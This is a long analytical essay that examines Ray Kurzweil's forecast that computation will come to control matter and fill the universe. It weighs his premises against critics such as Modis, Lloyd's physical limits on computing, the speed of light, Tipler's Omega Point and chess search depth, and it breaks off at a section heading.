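# Can Computation Transcend the Physical World? Kurzweil's Argument and Its Critics

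## What Kurzweil claims computation will do to the physical world

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who has argued since the 1980s that machines will overtake human intelligence. He goes further than most people who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI), predicting that growing computing power will produce an intelligence great enough to rearrange matter as it chooses, and that this intelligence will spread from Earth until it fills the universe. His prediction can be summarized as the claim that computation will transcend the physical world, though his own wording is more careful than that in some places and less careful in others.

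### Kurzweil and his books

*Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, an MIT News report on a lecture he gave in October 2025, describes his career. After studying computer science and literature at MIT, Kurzweil developed a product that could recognise print in any font and read it aloud for blind people, and then built music synthesizers. He later worked on language technology at Google and is now chief AI officer of Beyond Imagination, a robotics firm he co-founded. He has also written books about where computing leads, including *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The two most relevant here are *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and its sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

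People take Kurzweil's forecasts seriously partly because some of the early ones came true. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, credits him with saying in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000 (it happened in 1997) and in 1999 that airborne drones would be commonplace in war by 2009. In 2010 Kurzweil scored his own accuracy at 86 percent, though some independent estimates were much lower. Even if his figure is right, a good record of predicting what machines would soon be able to do lends little support to a forecast about stars.

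### The claim in his own words

Kurzweil's clearest statement about physics comes from *The Intelligent Universe* (Kurzweil, 2002), a talk that the website Edge published that November. He complains that cosmologists treat intelligence as trivial, with no bearing on how the universe ends. He calls most of what exists "dumb matter", because simple mechanical processes control it, and predicts that intelligence will overcome it. He says a sufficiently advanced civilisation will manipulate the natural laws so subtly that it "effectively overrules" them, though "not by literally repealing" them. Once its machinery works at the scale of molecules and below, he says, the civilisation can use the laws of physics to create "any outcome" it decides on.

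Kurzweil gives the example of large asteroids, which strike the Earth every few tens of millions of years. He expects that no more will hit, because people will see the next one coming and send a probe to destroy it.

The asteroid example shows what "overrule" means. The probe obeys the same mechanics as the rock. Physics determines where an asteroid will go if nobody touches it, but leaves open whether somebody will. Stopping one still requires warning, a rocket and enough energy to move its mass. Kurzweil goes from this to controlling any outcome whatever in a couple of sentences, though even controlling a star would be far harder than stopping an asteroid.

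Kurzweil expects intelligence to grow "in", by computing with ever finer structures of matter, and "out", by using more matter. He predicts that it will saturate the solar system sometime in the 22nd century, meaning that it will use the available matter and energy for computation about as well as physics permits. It will then spread to the rest of the universe. The expansion will be slow if the speed of light is a firm limit. If there are shortcuts, such as wormholes (hypothetical tunnels between distant regions of space), he thinks intelligence could fill the whole universe within 300 years, though he stresses that this part is conjecture.

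In an interview, *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil (2003) says that gravity and other forces might cause the universe to fly apart, but that the civilisation that fills it will decide to do something different. He does not explain how it would do so. He answers "Exactly" when the interviewer asks whether he means that technology will put our intelligence into unintelligent matter, as "a purely physical accomplishment".

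In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil addresses a problem for his theory, the lack of visible alien civilisations. If a civilisation needs only a few centuries to get from its first mechanical calculators to saturating its neighbourhood with computation, then any civilisation with a million-year head start should have visibly transformed its part of the sky. Astronomers see no such transformation. Kurzweil concludes that humanity is in the lead and that no other civilisation exists, at least within view. This conclusion preserves his theory, but the same observation would also fit if civilisations do arise and never saturate their neighbourhoods.

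### The six epochs and the Singularity

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides all of history into six stages, each of which uses the information-processing methods of the one before to build something new. In the first epoch, physics and chemistry, the structure of atoms and molecules carries information. Biology comes next, with information stored in DNA, and then brains, which hold it in patterns of neurons. Technology is the fourth epoch. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with the technology it has made. In the sixth, which Kurzweil titles "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to compute with them. The stages arrive faster and faster, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. The first four epochs are a rather selective history, and the last two are forecasts. Putting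 all six in one sequence makes the forecasts look like a continuation of that history, but a critic will want him to show that they are.

Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean the period in which the fifth epoch begins. He dates it to about 2045 and defines it as a time when technical change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* points out that his version is vaguer than that of earlier writers, who meant only the arrival of superintelligence, beyond which prediction breaks down. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965. He reasoned that since designing machines is itself an intellectual task, the machine could design better machines than itself and set off an "intelligence explosion". Neither Good's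 definition nor later ones exempt the machine from physical law.

The word "Singularity" may cause some of the confusion. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of the 2024 book, calls Kurzweil's Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design" and notes that the term refers in mathematics to the point where a model breaks down, and in astrophysics to the centre of a black hole, where the laws of physics do not apply. A reader who knows only the name could easily suppose that physics will fail in 2045. Kurzweil's own comparison, in *The Six Epochs*, is to the function y = 1/x. As x shrinks towards zero, y grows past any given number but never reaches infinity, because division by zero is undefined. He writes that technical progress will likewise look like a vertical line to people living through it, while its rate of growth remains finite.

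### What he has said since

*The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps Kurzweil's two best-known dates: human-level AI in 2029 and the merger of people with machines in 2045. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news summary of the book, lists the steps between and after: digital copies of particular people around the end of this decade, brain interfaces and tiny robots in the 2030s, and bodies and minds rebuilt beyond their natural limits in the 2040s and 2050s. Mediafax adds that these are predictions and that nobody has demonstrated the capabilities. The book also seems to keep Kurzweil's six epochs, though the source for this is expanding.mind's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, an unofficial outline and so weak evidence. In that outline, the sequence ends with matter turned into "computronium", which is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.

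Kurzweil's tone about machinery has changed a little. In 2005 he expected manufacturing devices based on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to make almost any physical product in the 2020s. By 2024 he described medical robots of that size as a long-term goal and was frank about the obstacles. In *Công nghệ này sẽ giúp 'kéo dài tuổi thọ'*, an extract from the Vietnamese edition, he warns readers against picturing a miniature submarine in the bloodstream. Water is a powerful solvent at that scale, so the robots would have to be made of an extremely tough, diamond-like material. Friction with the surrounding fluid outweighs everything else, and he compares moving through it to swimming in a pool of peanut butter. The robots could hardly carry enough power or processing, so they would have to draw energy from their surroundings and either take instructions from outside or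 compute in groups. A body might need several hundred billion of them.

His most recent statements are mainly about the human body. MIT News reports that in the October 2025 lecture he said that by 2045 "our intelligence will no longer be constrained" and would expand a millionfold. He means constrained by the brain, which he expects molecule-sized robots to connect to the cloud in the 2030s. He also predicted that by about 2032 medical progress would give people back a year of life expectancy for each year they live.

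In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to link brains to computers using particles inhaled through the nose. "Ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said at the announcement. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Subsense is still running experiments on mice and that the headset it showed was a mock-up that did not work. Kurzweil's latest remarks, published that November in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), are broader. He says that the point of humans is to reach greater frontiers, and that putting language and purpose into machines is one way of expanding who we are. On these occasions he neither returns to wormholes and the destiny of the universe nor retracts his statements from 2002 to 2005, so those statements remain the source for his claim about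 physics.

### Three readings of the claim

"Computation will transcend the physical world" can mean at least three things. Read literally, it means that some future mind will do what the laws of nature forbid. On the practical reading, those laws still hold, but a civilisation becomes so good at working with them that they no longer limit what it can do in practice. The modest reading is only that technology will get much better, bringing longer lives and cheaper goods, while many physical limits still matter.

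Kurzweil holds the practical reading. The plainest evidence is his 2002 disclaimer about repealing the laws of physics, but the rest of his writing fits it too. He treats the speed of light as a limit according to present understanding and calls any way around it highly speculative. He designs his peanut-butter robots around the laws of physics, which would be pointless if he expected those laws to stop applying. His definition of intelligence also assumes scarcity. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* quotes him calling it "the ability to use limited resources in an effective way". The subtitle of his 2005 book is *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and the limits he promises to overcome are biological ones, a slow brain and a body that wears out. A person could escape both without breaking any law of physics. Critics who answer that no computer can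 repeal thermodynamics are right, but they are disputing a stronger claim than Kurzweil makes.

In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil first says that every level of computation he has discussed is finite, even that of a universe that computes with everything in it. He then speculates that a future civilisation might create or colonise other universes, and that its intelligence could then eventually exceed any finite level. As with 1/x when x approaches zero, the total would be finite at every moment but would have no permanent ceiling. This still depends on physics, since he makes it conditional on there being a physical way to reach another universe. But the finite limits he concedes restrain his argument less than they first appear to.

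Kurzweil must expect more than better medicine and faster chips, because he says that a civilisation will decide whether the universe flies apart. His recent interviews often suggest the more modest view, which would be much easier to defend.

The practical reading also has a weakness, the phrase "any outcome". If the laws of physics still apply, a civilisation can bring about at most the outcomes those laws permit with the matter, energy and time within its reach. That range may be vast or disappointingly small. We cannot infer which from the civilisation's intelligence, because the range depends on the laws and the available resources.

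### The four premises

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Growth: computing power keeps rising.
2. Intelligence: more computing power means more intelligence.
3. Knowledge: more intelligence means rapid discovery.
4. Control: knowledge means power over matter.

The conclusion is that intelligence will come to arrange the matter around it, and eventually all matter, as it decides.

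Kurzweil offers something in support of each step, and the support differs in kind. For growth he has data: in 2005 he put the doubling time for the power of information technology at about a year. For intelligence he has an argument about the brain. He grants in *The Six Epochs* that computer capacity is not the sole determinant of intelligence, so faster hardware needs the right software, and in the 2002 talk he proposes to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. The task looks manageable to him because the genome that specifies a brain is small. It comes to about 800 million bytes, which compression reduces to roughly 23 million. A grown brain holds millions of times more information than that, and he explains the difference by random wiring that then organises itself as the brain learns from its environment. So even on his account, a great deal of what makes a brain intelligent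 comes in from outside. (The AI systems of the 2020s took another route and learned from huge quantities of text and images, without waiting for a finished model of the brain.)

Kurzweil illustrates the growth of knowledge with a thought experiment. If scientists were a million times more intelligent than today's and also worked a million times faster, he writes, an hour would bring a century of progress. A million hours is about 114 years, but this counts only hours of thought. It amounts to a century of progress only if progress consists of thinking, or if everything else scientists do, such as growing cells or waiting for a telescope, speeds up by the same factor. Kurzweil does not argue for this assumption in the passage. The writer Kevin Kelly calls it "thinkism".

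To explain how computation will control the physical world, Kurzweil relies mostly on nanotechnology, which he expects to make it possible to manipulate physical reality molecule by molecule, and on his confidence that a great enough intelligence will find whatever shortcuts exist.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A faster computer still gets the wrong answer if its program is poor. A brilliant physicist with no data cannot tell which of two consistent theories is true. Astronomers know a good deal about how the Sun will age but cannot do anything about it. The whole argument is also weaker than its individual steps make it seem. If someone makes the fairly generous estimate that each premise has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the conclusion gets about a 40% chance.

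The premises also depend on one another in a way that isn't clear from the list. Kurzweil expects growth to continue after silicon chips reach their limits because engineers will learn to build computers out of molecules, which is already a form of control over matter. If that control comes slowly, growth may slow too.

### A chess problem and a drug

Most of the disagreement over the knowledge premise is about the difference between two sorts of problem. In the first sort, the solver already has all the information needed to find the answer. An example is a chess problem in which White is to move and force checkmate in six. The rules are short and complete, the board shows everything relevant about the position, and the solver finds the answer by working through moves and replies. Search depth is how many steps ahead, or how far into a space of possibilities, a computer can look when the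 rules are already known. More computing power directly increases it. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was scornful of computer chess in 1992, and five years later a computer beat him. Kurzweil tells that story to illustrate exponential growth, and for chess it is a fair illustration.

A chemist may know the position of every atom in a new heart drug and still not know whether patients who take it live longer, because no one has a complete set of rules for the human body from which to work out the answer. Researchers have to give the drug to some patients and not to others, then wait. If they want to know how many are alive after five years, they have to wait five years, even if their computers become a million times faster. The experimental bottleneck is this limit on how fast people can make discoveries, set by how fast they can observe and test the world, however fast they or their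 machines can think.

At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that researchers had already done this in mice, by blocking a gene that controls fat storage, and that drugs for people would be available in five to ten years. Ten years later there was no such drug. The weight-loss drugs that have succeeded since then work mainly by making people less hungry. In 2003 researchers had the idea and the result in mice, but nobody knew how the treatment would work in people, and nobody could work that out from the mice.

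Kurzweil's answer to this, in his 2025 lecture, was a forecast that simulated "digital trials" will replace trials on human patients. If that worked, the drug would become something like the chess problem, because the computer would contain the body's rules and could calculate the outcome. But a simulated patient can respond to a drug only in ways the simulation already provides for, and researchers have to learn those responses from real patients first.

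## How far computing power can grow

Kurzweil's premise about the growth of computing power has more data behind it than his other three. Engineers have been making computers faster and cheaper for more than a century, and the improvement has been exponential for long stretches. People disagree about what drives this growth and where it will stop. Kurzweil's most ambitious forecast for the universe assumes that computing power will increase a thousandfold every decade for 300 years.

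### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Doubling every year for a decade multiplies computing power per dollar by 1,024, which matches the "at least" a thousandfold per decade in his 2002 talk.

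Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last part of this curve. The earlier parts cover the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, then machines made of relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil calls each of these technologies a paradigm, with chips as the fifth. Vacuum tubes stopped improving when engineers could not shrink them further and still keep the vacuum inside. By then radio makers were already using transistors, and the computer industry switched to them. Kurzweil expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and a sixth paradigm, circuits built in three dimensions, to replace them.

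He explains the trend by feedback. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper. By 2002, Kurzweil said, a designer chose some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of detail below them, so each generation of computers helped to build the next. His 2001 essay puts this into equations. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

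dW/dt = kW,

where k is a constant, and the solution is exponential growth. He then adds a second loop. As computers get better, people spend more on them, and if spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself keeps rising. (There is a slip in his algebra here, and the formula he ends with is not the "double exponential" he calls it, but his assumptions do lead to one.)

The result depends heavily on computing power (V) being proportional to knowledge (W). If improvements get harder to find, so that computing power rises only as the square root of knowledge, the same feedback makes computing power grow by the same amount each year. Kurzweil considers his assumption cautious, because separate advances in circuits, wiring and processor design multiply one another's effect. That fairly describes the decades he studied, but his equations have no term for physical limits or a shortage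 of ideas, so we can't use them to predict whether the next decades will be similar.

### S-curves and the selection of milestones

Kurzweil's most persistent critic on this point is Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who collected some of the data that Kurzweil uses. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows the logistic function,

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

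where M is the final ceiling, t₀ is the time when growth reaches half of it, and α sets how steep the rise is. The rate of growth is proportional both to how much growth has happened and to how much remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while there are few of them and plenty of grass, then more slowly as the grass runs out. The graph has the shape of a stretched S.

Early in its life, an S-curve is almost the same as an exponential. Modis calculates that the two curves differ by 15% when growth has reached 13% of its ceiling, which he thinks is enough for an observer to tell them apart. At 1% of the ceiling they differ by only about 1%, which is too little to detect in real measurements. So if a trend still looks exponential, its ceiling is probably at least several times higher than today's level, but it could be ten times higher or ten billion times higher.

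Kurzweil accepts that single technologies follow S-curves. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, otherwise sceptical of his optimism, grants in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil knows every apparent exponential is really some other curve. In a talk published by Terasem Journals, Kurzweil argues that the overall exponential is a series of S-curves. Unlike rabbits that run out of grass, researchers can invent a replacement when a technology nears its limit. The approaching limit puts them under pressure to do so, and in computing they have succeeded each time.

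Modis answers that a series of small S-curves usually sits inside a larger one. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves, Italy built its railways in three, and both totals levelled off. The comparisons are slightly unfair, since the number of stable elements was always fixed, but they do show that a run of successful replacements can end.

Computing has changed paradigm only four times so far. Xue and Ratner's *Molecular Electronics* explains why a fifth change is hard. A new kind of switch that works on a laboratory bench must also work among millions of others. It has to strengthen the signals it handles, drive several other switches at once, and be unaffected by what those switches do afterwards. Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can do all of this, but many other ingenious devices cannot. Transistors still do nearly all the world's computing in 2026. Kurzweil was partly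 right about the third dimension, since manufacturers now stack some chips, especially memory chips, in layers. But the molecular computers that he said in 2002 would arrive "in plenty of time" have not replaced silicon.

Modis has also tried, less successfully, to estimate the ceiling. Kurzweil often writes that a trend is approaching its "knee", the point where growth starts to look explosive. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) looked at world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip, and judged that each had reached its knee at between 3% and 28% of its final ceiling. He concluded that the most powerful computers would never exceed about 10^25 operations per second. But in the same article he shows that an exponential has no knee. Where it seems to take off depends on the scale of the graph, so we cannot use that point to work out the ceiling.

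Two of his forecasts from 2012 have already failed. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. The newest chip on his graph, Intel's Poulson, had about 3 billion, so his limit was roughly 25 billion. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, though it is a different type of processor from the Intel chips he counted. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stall for a while at 33% of the population, but by 2022 well over half the people there were online.

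Modis's criticism of Kurzweil's historical charts is stronger. The charts plot the major events since the beginning of the universe and show the gaps between them shrinking. Modis had gathered the underlying lists of events himself. He says that one consisted of his own guesses, another came without dates, so he added them, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had put online. Kurzweil took Modis's fourteen lists, added the average of thirteen of them as a fifteenth, and presented the result as evidence from fifteen independent sources.

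Even lists of milestones compiled honestly may be biased towards the present. Somebody once told Modis he should have included Facebook, because it was just as important as the internet. If people remember recent events better and rate them more highly, milestones will seem to crowd together near the present, whatever century the list is made in. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, had already asked whether Kurzweil was playing connect-the-dots with an arbitrary selection of events.

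When Modis fitted an exponential to his milestones, it predicted new ones in about 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within a year after that. His S-curve put the next milestone in 2033. Two decades after his first forecast, Modis found in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three early milestones had appeared. Then Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and put the next one at 2050–2052. By his count, AI arrived several years before the S-curve's date of 2033 and well after the exponential's date of 2009. The exponential forecast has clearly failed, but the method can't settle much else because it depends on one man's opinion of what counts as a milestone. The record of computer hardware is better evidence, because anyone can measure how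 fast a machine runs and look up what it cost.

### Better chips and bigger budgets

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain has by about 2023, a forecast we can now check. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in every connection.

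In January 2025 Nvidia launched a consumer graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5090, at $1,999. It performs about 2 × 10^14 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI work, so $1,000 bought about 10^14 operations per second. Kurzweil had predicted about 200 times as much for 2023. Some AI programs can use less precise 4-bit numbers, but even with those the card falls short of his prediction by a factor of about 25.

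Growth has also fallen short of Kurzweil's figure of a thousandfold per decade, and the doubling time has not kept shrinking as he expected. According to the formula he fitted to his historical data, $1,000 bought about 2.5 × 10^9 calculations per second in 2000. Reaching 10^14 in 25 years takes growth of about seventyfold per decade, or about 160-fold if we count 4-bit operations. Seventyfold is still remarkable, though the comparison is rough because an operation on a graphics card is not quite the same as an instruction on a home computer in 2000.

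The total computing used to train the largest AI systems has grown much faster than this. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and outside estimates for the largest training runs of 2025 are at least a thousand times higher. A thousandfold increase in five years is twice the pace Kurzweil claimed. But each chip in the later runs was only about ten times as fast as those that trained GPT-3, and it cost more. Most of the increase came from buying many more chips and running them for longer.

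Kurzweil can fairly count growth that comes from rising expenditure, since that is part of his law, but it cannot last as long as he needs. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a computer may one day spend a trillion. Another thousandfold increase would cost a quadrillion dollars, several times what the world economy produces in a year. Electricity imposes a similar limit. In 2025 and 2026 companies were building data centres that draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A data centre a thousand times bigger would need a terawatt, and all the world's power stations produce about 3.5 terawatts on average. In the long run, then, growth has to come from more operations per dollar and per joule.

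### The most that a kilogram can compute

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calls Moore's law a law of human ingenuity, not of nature. He works out how far computing power could grow if the laws of nature were the only limit, using the example of an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and takes up one litre.

He starts with speed. To perform an operation, a computer has to change from one physical state to another that is distinguishable from it, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for such a change. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

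2E/(πħ)

operations per second. The most energy that a kilogram can supply is all of its mass converted by Einstein's E = mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules. Putting that into the formula gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Clever design cannot raise the total. If a builder divides the energy among ten processors, each runs at a tenth of the speed.

Memory depends on how many different states the matter can take. A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂N bits. Entropy measures the number of states, so Lloyd calculated the greatest entropy that a kilogram's worth of energy can have inside a litre and got about 2 × 10^31 bits. To reach that limit, the laptop must turn all its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million degrees. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion, and nobody knows how to contain one in a litre or program it.

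Heat is another problem. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found that a computer has to release heat when it erases information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two starting states lead to the same final state. The basic laws of motion never merge two states into one, so the difference between them must survive somewhere. It ends up as heat, in the random motion of nearby molecules. Erasing a bit releases at least k_BT ln 2 joules, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature.

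Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. Swapping 0 for 1 and 1 for 0 loses nothing, because a second swap restores the original, so it has no minimum energy requirement. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can carry out any calculation using only reversible steps. Computing therefore need not produce any heat in principle, but real machines make errors, and correcting them requires throwing information away. Lloyd estimates that his laptop could tolerate no more than about one error in ten billion operations. Even then it would have to take in energy and shed heat at a rate of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun.

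Kurzweil avoids the fireball by using a lower figure. *The Singularity Is Near Epilogue* (2005) puts the potential of a one-kilogram "cold" computer at 10^42 operations per second. Such a computer remains ordinary matter and computes through the usual interactions between its particles. Lloyd makes a similar estimate. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and if each stored one bit and could change it 10^15 times a second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second. At the same speed, Kurzweil's figure would require about a hundred bits per nucleus.

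Even a cold computer would have to be almost perfectly reversible to stay cold. If it ran at 10^42 operations per second at room temperature and erased one bit in every billion operations, by Landauer's formula it would give off about 3 terawatts, nearly as much as all the world's power stations generate. To keep the heat down to a kilowatt, about what a toaster produces, it could erase only one bit in every three billion billion operations. Reading out its memory would also be very slow. Lloyd points out that even a smaller machine with 10^23 bits would take thousands of years to send its contents through a connection carrying a trillion bits per second.

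Exponential growth would reach these enormous limits within a few centuries. One leading AI chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. If computing power grew a thousandfold per decade from there, it would reach 10^42 in 90 years and Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10^50 in about 120. The computing power that $1,000 buys has grown seventyfold per decade since 2000, and at that rate reaching the two limits would take about 145 and 195 years. Under Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, it would take about 180 and 240, close to the 250 years that Xue and Ratner calculated in 2005. All of these estimates assume that nothing slows the growth and that somebody can build the machines.

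So the laws of physics allow at most two or three more centuries of exponential improvement in the computing power of a given amount of matter. Kurzweil roughly agrees, writing in his 2001 essay that the limits won't matter in this century but will become an issue "within a couple of centuries". After that, a civilisation can get more computing power only by using more matter.

### Saturating the universe in 300 years

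In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil bases his 300-year forecast on computing power growing a thousandfold per decade, which multiplies it by 10^90 over thirty decades. He compares this factor with Lloyd's estimate that the particles in the universe represent about 10^90 bits, and concludes that computing will have outgrown the universe by then.

One number is a ratio between future and present computing power and the other is an amount of memory, so the second cannot be inferred from the first. The epilogue to Kurzweil's 2005 book uses 10^90 for a third quantity, the number of calculations per second that the universe could support.

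Correcting the mistake doesn't weaken his forecast, though. In 2002 he put the combined power of all human brains at 10^26 calculations per second and said that machines had millions of times less, which would be perhaps 10^20. Reaching the epilogue's 10^90 calculations per second would require a 10^70-fold increase, which would take about 233 years at his rate. With consistent units, he could have named an earlier date.

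A more serious problem is that the 300-year figure depends on getting around the speed of light. If nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation that has been expanding for t years can occupy, at most, a sphere with a radius of t light-years and a volume of (4/3)πt³ cubic light-years. Once the matter inside is computing as fast as physics allows, total computing power can grow only as fast as the sphere's volume.

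The sphere's volume grows with the cube of time, which is far slower than exponential growth. After 100 years of expansion it grows by about 3% a year, and after 300 years by about 1%. A thousandfold increase per decade requires about 100% a year, so Kurzweil's growth rate must fall sharply soon after the expansion begins, however intelligent the civilisation is.

Counting the stars within reach leads to the same conclusion. There are about 0.003 to 0.004 stars per cubic light-year near the Sun, so a sphere with a radius of 300 light-years, or about 113 million cubic light-years, holds about 350,000 to 450,000 stars. Our galaxy alone has at least 100 billion. This estimate assumes that the expansion starts today, but Kurzweil expects it to start within 200 years, once the solar system is nearly saturated. If it takes that long, only 100 of his 300 years are left for travelling, and the sphere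 holds about 15,000 stars.

The machines in such a sphere would also have trouble acting as one mind. A message takes 600 years to cross a sphere with a 300-light-year radius. Lloyd describes the same problem on a much smaller scale. The larger a computer is, the longer its parts have to work independently before they receive messages from one another.

Kurzweil conceded most of this in a conversation with the physicist Frank Tipler that Terasem Journals published. He said that filling the universe might take a small number of centuries if light speed is not a limit, and "billions of years" if it is. He then suggested possible ways round the limit. Wormholes might have formed shortly after the Big Bang and still exist. He also mentioned disputed measurements suggesting that the speed of light had changed by 4.5 parts in 100 million over two billion years, and reasoned that if it can change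 at all, engineers might learn to make it change more. Tipler answered that these suggestions contradict the laws of physics as currently understood.

### Tipler's collapsing universe

Tipler thinks that known physics permits unlimited computation, and even requires it, so his objection was not that Kurzweil expected too much. In his book *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he argued that the universe will stop expanding and collapse, and that intelligent life will spread through it and steer the collapse. He calls the end state the Omega Point. In the conversation with Kurzweil, he said that the power of intelligent machines would become "total and infinite at the final singularity". By "final singularity" he means the last moment of the collapse, which is unrelated to the singularity that Kurzweil predicts for 2045.

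Mathematically, a computer in a collapsing universe could perform infinitely many operations in a finite time. By Lloyd's formula, a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy. A collapsing universe gets hotter, and if it shrinks faster in some directions than in others, the resulting temperature differences can drive machinery. Suppose, for illustration, that the usable energy doubles each time the remaining time halves. Then a computer can perform as many operations in the first half of the last second as in the next quarter, and as many again in the next eighth. Because the remaining time can be halved indefinitely, the number of operations has no limit. The speed of light also becomes less of a constraint, because distances shrink until signals can cross the whole universe repeatedly.

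The Omega Point requires the universe to collapse. In 1998 two teams of astronomers measuring the distances to exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The usual explanation is dark energy, an energy of empty space that pushes the universe apart. If its density stays constant, the universe never collapses and there is no Omega Point. Tipler has since argued that intelligent life could cancel the acceleration by converting ordinary matter into energy on a huge scale, through a process that nobody has observed. That makes the theory much weaker, because life must now cause the collapse that was supposed to give it unlimited power. Since 2024, results from DESI, a large survey of galaxies, have hinted that dark energy may be getting weaker. This makes the very distant future less certain than it seemed, but weaker dark energy would not by itself mean that the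 universe will collapse.

The acceleration also undermines the slower version of Kurzweil's forecast, in which intelligence spreads no faster than light over billions of years. If the acceleration continues, a signal leaving Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 billion light-years away, because the space in between is expanding too fast. The observable universe extends to about 46 billion light-years, so around 95% of its volume is already out of reach, and that share is growing.

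## What faster computers can find by searching

Kurzweil's second premise, that more computing power means more intelligence, is most likely to hold in games and mathematics, where the computer has the complete rules. If extra speed helped little there, it would be unlikely to help more in medicine or engineering.

### How many moves a faster computer gains

In a typical chess position, the player whose turn it is has about 35 legal moves. Computer scientists call this number the branching factor, b. Each of the 35 moves allows about 35 replies, so after one move by each side the game can have gone 35², or 1,225, ways. After d moves, counting White's and Black's separately, it can have gone b^d ways. A computer that can examine N positions can therefore follow every line to the depth d at which b^d = N, which gives

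d = ln N / ln b.

A computer that is a thousand times faster examines a thousand times as many positions in the same time. If each position has b legal moves, this adds ln 1,000 / ln b moves to the search depth, however deep the search already was. The gain is 6.9 / 3.56, or about 2 moves, in chess and about 1.25 moves in Go, where a player has about 250 legal moves. A decade of growth at Kurzweil's rate, a thousandfold, therefore lets a chess program that tries every move search one move further for White and one for Black. At the seventyfold growth per decade that buyers have had since 2000, the gain in chess is 1.2 moves.

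Chess programs can search further ahead by skipping moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose a program has found one move that keeps the game level, then examines a second and finds that the opponent could reply by taking its queen. It can reject the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because one good reply is enough to make that move worse than the first. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as trying everything. It saves the most work if the program tries the best moves first and none if it tries the worst first. In the best case, the number of positions falls from b^d to about b^(d/2), so the program can search twice as far ahead for the same N, and a thousandfold speed-up lets it search about 4 moves further.

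A checkmate in six takes 11 moves, six by White and five by Black. To follow every line, a computer would have to examine 35^11 positions, or about 10^17. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million a second and would have needed 15 years. Perfect ordering reduces the number to about 1.9 billion, which Deep Blue could have examined in less than ten seconds. Without it, a computer would have to be about 50 million times faster to finish in the same time.

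Two extra moves can decide a game against an opponent who can't see that far, so small gains in depth do make a program stronger. But no amount of speed will exhaust chess. Lloyd's one-kilogram "ultimate laptop", examining one position per operation, could follow every line only about 33 moves ahead in a second, and many games last 80 moves or more. (A program that recognised repeated positions would do better. But *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, puts the number of possible chess positions at 10^47, and the laptop has only 2 × 10^31 bits to remember them in.)

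### Learning where to look

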